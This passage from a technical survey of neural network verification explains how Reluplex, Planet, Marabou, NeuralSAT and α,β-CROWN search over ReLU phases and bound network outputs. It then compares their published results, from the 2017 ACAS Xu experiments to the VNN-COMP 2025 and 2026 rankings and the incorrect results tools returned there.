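In 2017, two research groups wrote their own verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, instead of handing whole queries to a general-purpose solver. Both search over phases as an SMT solver does and use simplex for the arithmetic. Reluplex modifies simplex to handle ReLUs directly, while Planet uses standard simplex to test each partial choice of phases against a relaxation of the network.

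### Reluplex

An ordinary SMT encoding turns every ReLU into an "or", so the SAT solver has to pick a phase before simplex can do anything useful. Katz and colleagues avoid this by extending the theory of linear arithmetic with a predicate, ReLU(z, a), that is true when a = max(0, z). A network query then becomes a list of constraints that must all hold, and the theory solver handles the ReLUs.

Simplex already tolerates variables that are temporarily out of bounds. Reluplex also tolerates broken ReLUs, meaning pairs in which a differs from max(0, z). It works in this order:

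- If a variable is out of bounds, repair it by the usual simplex rules. If no repair is possible, the current case is UNSAT.
- If all bounds hold but a ReLU is broken, either set z to the value of a or set a to max(0, z). Only a non-basic variable can change directly, so a pivot may have to come first.
- If the same ReLU has needed too many repairs, split on its phase.
- If nothing is broken, the answer is SAT.

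For the running query y ≥ 1.5, the search starts with every variable at 0 and with z1, z2 and y as the basic variables.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Still broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 1.5 |
| 1. swap y with a1, raise y to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | first ReLU |
| 2. swap z1 with x1, set z1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 ≤ 1, second ReLU |
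| 3. swap x1 with x2, lower x1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | second ReLU |
| 4. set a2 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | first ReLU |
| 5. swap a1 with y, set a1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The witness is (1, 0.5), and Reluplex finds it without splitting on either ReLU. Step 4 violates the first ReLU constraint again because a1 + a2 must equal y, which is still 1.5. Step 5 fixes this by increasing y, which the query allows.

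Repairs like these can continue forever, so Reluplex counts them. In the experiments, Katz and colleagues counted every pivot and every change of value made to repair a ReLU, and split on it when its count reached five, a limit they chose by trial. In the run above, the first ReLU's count reaches four. It would have reached five if the search had repaired that ReLU in step 5 by lowering z1 to 1, and had kept making that choice. Each time z1 falls, z2 rises by the same amount and breaks the second ReLU.

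A split creates one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0, and a small SMT core tracks the cases. Because the number of repairs between splits is limited, the search always ends. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested, ranged from 21 to 69 depending on the property. Kuper and colleagues call this approach lazy because the solver delays handling each "or" until it is necessary, and often it never is.

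### Bound tightening and rounding in Reluplex

Reluplex also removes many ReLUs from the search by tightening bounds as it runs. In each row of the tableau, the bounds on the non-basic variables imply a bound on the basic one. The ReLU is active if the new bounds require z or a to be positive, and inactive if they require z to be negative.

In the running example, this is enough to refute y ≥ 2.5 without a split. Neither weighted sum can exceed 2, so neither ReLU can output more than 2. Since a1 = y − a2, a1 must be at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The first ReLU is therefore active, and by the same argument so is the second. Only the case y = 2·x1 remains for simplex to refute, whereas the plain SMT encoding needed four refutations. The argument works for every threshold above 2, but the example is unusually favourable because neither ReLU can reach such a threshold alone. In a large network, many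 neurons contribute to each output, so the argument can seldom show that a particular neuron is active.

Tightening bounds takes time, so Katz and colleagues tightened them for one variable after every pivot and for the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots. On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the rest. When tightening raises a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, or drops the upper below the lower, Reluplex backjumps to the split that caused the contradiction.

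Reluplex has an optional shortcut for ReLUs that are almost stable. If a ReLU's input z can fall only slightly below 0, Reluplex can ignore the negative values and treat the ReLU as active. Any witness it then finds is genuine, but an UNSAT answer does not rule out witnesses with z below 0.

Reluplex uses a modified version of GLPK as its simplex engine. Katz and colleagues accepted its rounding errors because a large query can take millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. The program avoids pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it puts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations and compares the results with the values of the basic variables. If the differences add up to more than 0.000001, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations by a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed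 at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say these checks increase confidence in the answer but do not guarantee that it is correct.

### Planet

In Planet, the verifier by Ehlers, the SAT solver controls the search. Ehlers modified the main loop of MiniSat and left the linear programming solver, GLPK, unchanged. Each ReLU has one Boolean variable for each phase, and clauses ensure that exactly one of the two is true. Planet also handles max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs, by using one Boolean variable for each input that could be the largest. The first version of Reluplex did not support these neurons.

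Before the search begins, Planet builds the triangle relaxation and tightens it by rounds of linear programming with the query included. The search then repeats these steps:

1. The SAT solver applies unit propagation to the phases chosen so far.
2. Planet passes the neurons' bounds through the network to see whether the chosen phases fix any others. This takes time proportional to the size of the network, much less than a linear program.
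3. When nothing more follows, GLPK tests the chosen phases against the relaxation.
4. If the linear program has no solution, Planet adds a conflict clause. Otherwise the SAT solver guesses another phase.

Once every ReLU has a phase, a solution of the linear program is a witness.

A successful test is also useful, because Planet uses GLPK to minimise the total output of the ReLUs that have no phase yet. For the running query y ≥ 1.5, with no phases chosen, the minimum of a1 + a2 is 1.5. The two ReLUs therefore cannot both be inactive, and Planet adds the clause that at least one is active. Low outputs also tend to lie on the true ReLU curve instead of above it. For example, GLPK could return the input (0.75, 0.75) with a1 = 1.5 and a2 = 0, which are the network's real values there. Planet records that these phases are compatible and skips the linear program when the SAT solver chooses them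 later. Although it already has a witness, Planet continues until the SAT solver has assigned every phase.

Planet shortens its conflict clauses by solving a linear program that allows violations of the phase constraints and minimises their weighted sum. It then forbids the largest violation and solves again, until the program has no solution. The constraints whose violation it has forbidden form the conflict. Ehlers found that this step made the clauses much shorter, but on a difficult robustness query for a handwritten digit, Planet still learned long clauses and ran out of time.

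### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but it no longer uses the repair procedure by default. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe its replacement, DeepSoI, in *Marabou 2.0*. DeepSoI minimises the total error of all the ReLUs at once, extending the sum-of-infeasibilities method from optimisation, which minimises the total violation of bounds. In the running example, the relaxation allows a1 = a2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where both ReLUs should output 1, so the total error is 1. An error of 0 means the point is a real input with its real outputs. DeepSoI searches partly at random, but it provably converges to a solution if one exists. Marabou also uses this search to decide where to split, choosing the ReLU that has had the largest effect on the error.

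Like Dutertre and de Moura's solver, Marabou 2.0 represents a split as a change of bounds instead of a new equation. Wu and colleagues found that this more than halved the time spent in simplex.

Marabou now also uses much of the optimisation approach. At every stage of the search, a separate component propagates bounds through the layers and passes them to simplex. Users can replace the built-in simplex with Gurobi, or have Marabou tighten the bounds and then pass the whole query to Gurobi as a MILP problem. Wu and colleagues added the last option because each solver does well on some queries that are difficult for the other.

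NeuralSAT follows the standard SMT design more closely. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning with an abstraction-based theory solver. The theory solver computes an over-approximation of what the network can output under the chosen phases, and reports a conflict if none of these outputs satisfies the query. The over-approximation gets tighter as the search fixes more phases. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve the linear programs.

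### Branch and bound as a common description

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that SMT-style verifiers such as Reluplex and Planet, like MILP solvers, are forms of branch and bound. They treat verification as minimising a modified output of the network, which must stay positive for the property to hold. Branch and bound needs only two changes to give a yes-or-no answer. It discards every part of the problem in which the output is certainly positive, and it stops as soon as it finds an input with a negative output. Testing whether a relaxation has a solution with a non-positive output serves the same purpose as computing a lower bound on the output.

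The methods then differ in a few components. Bunel and colleagues also built new verifiers from the same components, under the name BaB.

| | Reluplex | Planet | MILP solver | BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it splits | on a ReLU repaired too often | on a phase chosen by the SAT solver | on a binary variable with a fractional value | on an input's range, or on a ReLU |
| How it rules out a part | a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u | triangle relaxation | triangle relaxation and cutting planes | triangle relaxation, rebuilt for every part |
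| How it looks for a counterexample | repairing broken ReLUs | by completing the choice of phases | heuristics and solutions of the relaxation | random inputs |

This description makes it easy to see which components could be better. For example, Reluplex limits a ReLU's output from above only by the constant u, while Planet uses the sloping side of the triangle as the upper limit. Planet builds its relaxation once, before the search, while BaB recalculates every neuron's bounds after each split. The version of BaB that splits on ReLUs uses the same triangles as Planet and splits in the same way, but it did far better on the collision-avoidance networks, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to the recalculated bounds. BaB took about a thousand times as long as Planet on each part, but made up for it by needing far fewer parts.

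Verifiers can also split the input ranges, which neither SMT-style verifier had done. On the running query y ≥ 2.5, the relaxation over the whole square allows y to reach 3. Halving the range of x1 gives maxima of 4/3 for negative x1 and 8/3 for positive x1, which rules out the query for negative x1. Halving the range of x2 in the positive half lowers the maximum to 2.5 in both quarters, because one of the two ReLUs is then always active, but 2.5 still satisfies the query. Halving the range of x1 again in each quarter lowers the maximum to at most 7/3, which proves the property with five parts in total, compared with three when splitting on ReLUs.

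Input splitting is more useful for networks with few inputs. In an image with 784 pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes little, so Marabou's parallel mode splits inputs by default only if there are at most ten. The choice of input also matters. The best version of BaB tries every possible split with a fast, loose bound before choosing one, which reduced the number of parts by a factor of about ten.

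### What the common description leaves out

When a relaxation rules out one part, branch and bound in this form discards that part but gains no information about the others, whereas an SMT solver's learned clause applies throughout the search. Bunel and colleagues mention that Reluplex and Planet analyse conflicts, but only as another way of discarding parts. This is correct within their framework, since a learned clause never changes the answer. But a learned clause can change the size of the search, which a comparison of splitting rules and relaxations would not show.

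The description also leaves out arithmetic and treats each computed limit as correct, whether the program used exact fractions or rounded numbers. This mattered in the team's own experiments. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, three MILP versions that only looked for a feasible solution sometimes returned invalid counterexamples. They stopped as soon as they found a solution with an output of 0, and with large big-M constants the real network's output at that input could be positive. The version that kept minimising until the output was negative gave the right answer every time. The two formulations are almost equivalent for an ideal solver, but with rounding, the optimisation version has the advantage of not stopping exactly on the threshold.

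Finally, the framework has no counterpart to the bit-vector theory that SMT solvers offer for networks in fixed-point arithmetic.

### Bounds without a linear programming solver

The running time of a branch-and-bound verifier depends on how quickly it can bound each part and how tight the bounds are. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces most linear programs with linear bound propagation, which needs little more than matrix multiplication. It places each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the sloping side of the triangle, and the lower line is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the output, the verifier replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, then each weighted sum with its formula, until only the inputs remain.

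In the running example, the upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound that the linear program found, but without any pivoting. The lower lines give y ≥ α1·z1 + α2·z2. Setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ 2·x1, and so a lower bound of −2, while setting both to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient ascent, a method taken from network training, and stop at any point. It adjusts the bounds of the hidden neurons in the same way.

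The β in the name concerns splits. Suppose the search has made both ReLUs active. Then y = 2·x1, and over the whole square the least value of that expression is −2. But the two phases require z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Subtracting non-negative multiples of these sums can only lower the expression, so

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·z1 − β2·z2

for any non-negative β1 and β2. With both set to 1, the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum for these phases. The multipliers play the same role as those in Farkas's lemma, but α,β-CROWN finds them by gradient ascent instead of simplex. They need not be optimal to be useful, because a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

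Each simplex pivot depends on the one before it, so the method is difficult to spread over thousands of processors. Propagation uses matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU much better, and the verifier can bound many parts of the search in one batch. But when propagation uses single-neuron triangles and the hidden neurons' bounds are fixed, even the best slopes and multipliers cannot give a tighter bound than the linear program over the same triangles.

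α,β-CROWN therefore takes two more techniques from optimisation. It adds cutting planes to the propagation, including some from a method called BICCOS, which infers them from parts of the search that the verifier has already ruled out. Such a cutting plane does much the same work as a learned clause. For smaller networks, according to the description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier can use a MILP formulation with hidden-neuron bounds computed by propagation. This combination makes sense given how much the speed of MILP solvers depends on those bounds.

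### Hybrids since 2025

Most modern verifiers do not divide the work as SMT solvers do. Isac and colleagues observe that these verifiers either mix the search over phases with the arithmetic or separate the two so completely that little information passes between them. Their verifier PICID, the extension of Marabou that learns clauses from proofs, returns to the SMT design. It connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL through a standard interface, so that PICID can benefit from progress in SAT solving. PICID represents only the phases as Boolean variables, whereas a general-purpose SMT solver does this for all the arithmetic constraints.

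PICID learns clauses with a variant of a method first developed to shrink proof certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms that delete unneeded deductions from a Marabou proof. The paper also suggests using the same analysis to find conflict clauses, and no verifier was known to do this at the time.

For example, suppose the search on the running query y ≥ 2.5 first makes the second ReLU active and then makes the first inactive. The contradiction follows from a1 = 0 and a2 ≤ 2, and the bound on a2 follows from the input region alone. The contradiction therefore doesn't depend on the second ReLU's phase, and the learned clause is that the first ReLU is active. If the verifier had included every choice made so far, the clause would have ruled out only half as many phase combinations.

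*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a design that combines most of these ideas. The verifier uses linear relaxations as much as possible. If they cannot settle a part of the problem, an "exactness gate" imposes the exact ReLU constraints on some of the unstable neurons, and the search splits only if this also fails. Farkas multipliers justify every step. The verifier learns both clauses about ReLU phases and linear inequalities that hold on the whole input region, and it shares them between parts of the problem.

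One rule in this design merges results from different parts into a single fact. In the input-splitting example, the relaxation proved y ≤ 4/3 on one half of the square and y ≤ 8/3 on the other. Together, these bounds imply that y ≤ 8/3 on the whole square, which improves on the original bound of 3. MILP solvers already do something similar for the quantity they optimise, since their dual bound is the weakest bound among the open nodes. Gokavarapu extends the idea to other inequalities and gives each merged fact its own certificate. The paper proves that the rules are sound but only outlines how to test them, so there is no evidence yet that sharing such facts saves more time than it takes.

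Two newcomers to the 2026 competition choose between existing methods as they run. Bright, from the University of Kent, uses bound propagation on a GPU and lets researchers add rules for when to pass part of the problem to a MILP solver. Vibecheck, by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, combines several kinds of bound propagation with MILP solving and a new branch-and-bound program for GPUs. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

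## How the approaches have performed on networks

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella tried off-the-shelf SMT solvers on neural networks in two papers, from 2010 and 2012. Their networks used sigmoids, smooth S-shaped activation functions that linear arithmetic cannot express, so they approximated each curve with straight segments before calling a solver. If the solver returned a counterexample caused only by the approximation, they refined the approximation and tried again. According to Katz and colleagues, the method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. The programs behind this and the other results from before 2025 have since changed or fallen out of use, but people still cite the old comparisons as evidence for one kind of solver or the other, so how the teams ran them still matters.

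### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers, 2017

The collision-avoidance networks come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn. Its rules originally filled a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. The prototype replaces this table with 45 networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) has its own network. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each of the five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

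Katz and colleagues picked two of these networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries, each to test whether one output can reach a given value. They gave every solver a four-hour time limit.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 (SMT) | 0 | – |
| Z3 (SMT) | 0 | – |
| Yices (SMT) | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSAT (SMT) | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi (MILP) | 3 | 1 each |
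| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |

Gurobi solved three queries, each faster than Reluplex did. Its logs show it finished quickly whenever it did not have to branch and timed out whenever it did. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and their lack of a built-in ReLU constraint.

All eight queries were satisfiable, so the test compares how quickly the programs find a witness, not how well they prove a property.

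The encodings also put the competing solvers at a disadvantage. In the appendix, Katz and colleagues say they gave the SMT solvers one if-then-else expression per ReLU, without the extra linear constraints that Ehlers had found helpful. For Gurobi, they used two 0-1 variables per ReLU that had to sum to 1, and a single constant M that they describe only as very large. They mention no bounds on individual neurons.

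If M were 1,000,000, the root relaxation of the two-ReLU example would let y reach 1,000,001 instead of 3. Gurobi's presolve may have recovered some bounds from the input ranges, but its timeouts are what one would expect from a loose encoding. The test shows that Reluplex beat Gurobi with this encoding, not that it beats mixed-integer programming in general.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

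A second experiment gives better evidence about proofs. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties that matter for the aircraft, and the table lists seven of them. "Clear of conflict" is the advice that no turn is needed.

| Property | Result | Average time per finished query |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
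| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 8 minutes (UNSAT), 39 minutes (SAT) |
| 3. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 UNSAT | 11 minutes |
| 4. The same if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 UNSAT | 5 minutes |
| 6. If the other aircraft is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 UNSAT | 50 hours |
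| 7. With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 timeout | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 SAT | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other three properties, each on a single network, in 5 to 28 hours. Altogether it settled 166 of 171 queries, 130 as UNSAT and 36 as SAT, using about ten days of computing for those it settled. For property 1 it needed about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of phases. Katz and colleagues ran none of the rival solvers on these properties, so the experiment does not show how Reluplex compares with them.

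Properties 2 and 8 failed. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

Running times depended heavily on the size of the input region. In a robustness test around one input, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.1, but only 6 seconds when the limit was 0.01. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires two copies of the network in one query, but they succeeded only on small networks.

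### The optimisation side answers

Tjeng and colleagues used both their MILP verifier and Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that makes a network choose a particular wrong label. They measured the size of a change by the largest change to any pixel. The MILP verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster on average.

Tjeng and colleagues took their Reluplex times from a 2018 paper by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues instead of running it themselves, so differences in hardware may account for part of the gap. The task also suits an optimisation solver, which can minimise the size of the change directly. A solver that returns only yes or no must test one size after another, halving the remaining interval each time. Ten such queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length, so the repeated queries might explain a factor of about ten, but not 1,000.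 Bounds probably explain much of the rest, since Tjeng and colleagues' verifier became about 1,300 times slower without separate upper and lower bounds.

Their results on robustness are easier to interpret because they do not depend on another tool's running time. For one digit classifier, they found the exact share of test images that some permitted change can make the network misclassify. The share was 4.38% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the verifier proved the network robust on all the other images. Nobody had previously determined such a figure exactly for this kind of change. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

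The exact figures also show how much an attack can miss. For a version of the same classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.4, a strong attack found counterexamples for 39.22% of the test images. The true figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed counterexamples for almost a tenth of the test set.

On a network with 500 ReLUs, an incomplete verifier by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues proved robustness for 372 images on which the mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) verifier ran out of time. The network had been trained with the same relaxation that the incomplete verifier uses, which made its robustness easier for that verifier to prove.

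Bunel and colleagues compared SMT-style verifiers, a MILP solver and their own branch-and-bound methods on a shared set of test cases, in what they describe as the first experimental comparison of the existing methods. Their best new method was almost 100 times faster than the previous state of the art. They attribute the speedup to better bounds, different kinds of splits and better rules for choosing among them. Their MILP encoding used separate lower and upper bounds for every neuron, which made the comparison fairer than using one huge constant would have. But those bounds could come from interval arithmetic, which gives looser bounds than the linear programming that Tjeng and colleagues used when necessary.

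### Why the old comparisons are unfair

In all three comparisons, the winning program belonged to the team that ran the test. This can happen without bad faith, because a team knows how to get the best from its own program and often gives the others a textbook encoding. For network queries, the encoding can matter more than the choice of solver.

In the 2017 test, the SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions, while Gurobi and Reluplex rounded, so some of the SMT solvers' extra time went into making their answers more reliable. Katz and colleagues expected exact arithmetic to slow a solver at least tenfold, but a tenfold slowdown would not fully explain the difference. Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds per query, and ten times that is about a quarter of an hour, far below the four-hour limit. Unless the fractions grew enormously, the search itself must have been the larger problem.

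Results also depend on the test cases and the solver version. A method that splits input ranges can do well on an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and badly on a digit classifier, which has many more. New releases of a MILP solver change the presolve, cutting planes and heuristics that largely determine its performance. A Gurobi timeout from 2017 is therefore weak evidence about Gurobi today, and the same applies to old results for SMT solvers.

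### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP avoids several of these problems. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost, and each team configures its own tool, so nobody has to rely on a rival's encoding. A tool's score on a benchmark is a percentage of the best tool's points, which stops benchmarks with many queries from dominating the total. But the competition compares complete programs, so one cannot tell from the results which component of a tool is responsible for its performance.

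In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among the seven tools that finished, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 queries across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and three others for comparison.

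| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect results | General-purpose solvers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | none listed | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | none listed | none listed |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | Gurobi |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | none listed |
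| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | GLPK, optionally Gurobi |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | none listed |

No general-purpose SMT solver or standalone MILP solver entered as a verifier. Entrants used such solvers only as components of their tools. Several tools use Gurobi to solve linear or mixed-integer programs, and the newcomer n2v uses the open-source solver HiGHS for its linear programs. SobolBox, which looks for counterexamples by sampling, uses Z3 to read the input ranges from the property file and to compare the outputs it has found with the property, so Z3 never analyzes the network itself.

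Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a GPU. The runner-up, Vibecheck, finished only 65 points behind the winner, α,β-CROWN. An AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck in two months. More than half of the gap came from one traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks restrict most weights to −1 or 1. No tool proved any property on that benchmark, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

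NeuralSAT, the leading tool with an SMT design, fell from second to fourth place. Both competition reports list the same version of its code, so the tool may not have changed. PyRAT, by contrast, moved from a machine without a GPU to one with a GPU, and Vibecheck did not exist in 2025. NeuralSAT was also penalized for incorrect results. If those results had been timeouts, it would have scored about 1,866 points and placed third, still far behind the top two.

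The ACAS Xu benchmark gives an idea of the progress since 2017. It consists of the original ten properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries within the time limit of 116 seconds per query. The first 45 queries in the results appear to be property 1 on each network, and PyRAT answered every one of them in under three seconds. Reluplex needed 2.7 hours on average for the same property and timed out on four networks. Faster hardware explains some of this improvement, but is unlikely to explain a factor of more than 3,000 on its own.

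Many competition queries need no search over phases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, first runs an attack, then tries to prove the property with quickly computed linear bounds, and then with optimised ones. If these also fail, it stops. This was enough to settle 46% of the queries, including 149 of the 150 in a malware detection benchmark. Only the remaining queries can be used to compare search methods.

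### Incorrect results, and verdicts nobody could check

A tool earns 10 points for each correct result and loses 150 for each incorrect one, but its score on a benchmark cannot fall below 0, so errors past that point carry no further penalty. On a benchmark about classifying sentences, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 incorrect results, for a total of −3,270 points, which counted as 0. Without the errors, it would have earned 89 points from this benchmark in the final ranking.

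The organisers' count of incorrect results includes both false proofs and SAT answers without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes most of the tool's 955 errors to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error for the other tools.

SuperSimple's 14 errors all occurred on SAT-ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. It found counterexamples for 34 of the 50 satisfiable queries, but its attack missed the other 16, so the errors may be false proofs from its proof stage. That stage uses the same library of bounds as α,β-CROWN, and Tsao and Talbot saw α,β-CROWN make the same kind of mistake on this benchmark when they switched its attacks off. With attacks on, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 queries correctly in 2026. Its only incorrect result was on SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are designed to be hard for attacks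 to find.

Some scores depend on UNSAT answers that nobody confirmed. A tool called ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 queries about two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all queries with counterexamples that an attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT may well have proved all 200 properties, but a program that always answered UNSAT would have received the same score.

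SobolBox answers UNSAT when its samples and a local search have found no violation, an approach its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". It still got full marks on two benchmarks, the same score as tools that had produced proofs. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Size and difficulty

The competition networks vary greatly in size, but size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. In the table, "parameters" means the weights and constants learned during training.

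| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,047 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
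| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT solved most of the queries about VGGNet-16, the largest network, but proved nothing about the drone controller, the smallest. Some of the VGGNet-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most ReLUs in a fixed phase. The controller queries cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, and the tools had less than half a minute for each.

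Another benchmark tests the effect of unstable ReLUs more directly. It includes both original networks and versions that a program called ReluSplitter has rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The top two tools solved all 120 queries, while NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94.

The transformers in the table have the same basic design as today's language models, but the benchmark's designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one of their standard operations to make verification feasible. In the sentence benchmark, a separate language model converts each sentence to a list of numbers. The verifiers check only the small classifier that takes this list as input, so their proofs do not cover the language model.

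### Queries that still time out

Verification can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with certified training, which rewards provable robustness. α,β-CROWN then checked 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 4.99%. Those timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing.

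The share of images left undecided because the verifier timed out varied from 1.3% to 14.3% between networks. The highest share was for a wide network for small colour photographs, where each colour value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. α,β-CROWN proved this network correct and robust on 60.28% of the images, compared with 66.04% for a narrower version. But the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the narrow one 72.62%. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust, even though certified training aims to raise the percentage of images proved robust.

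The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.
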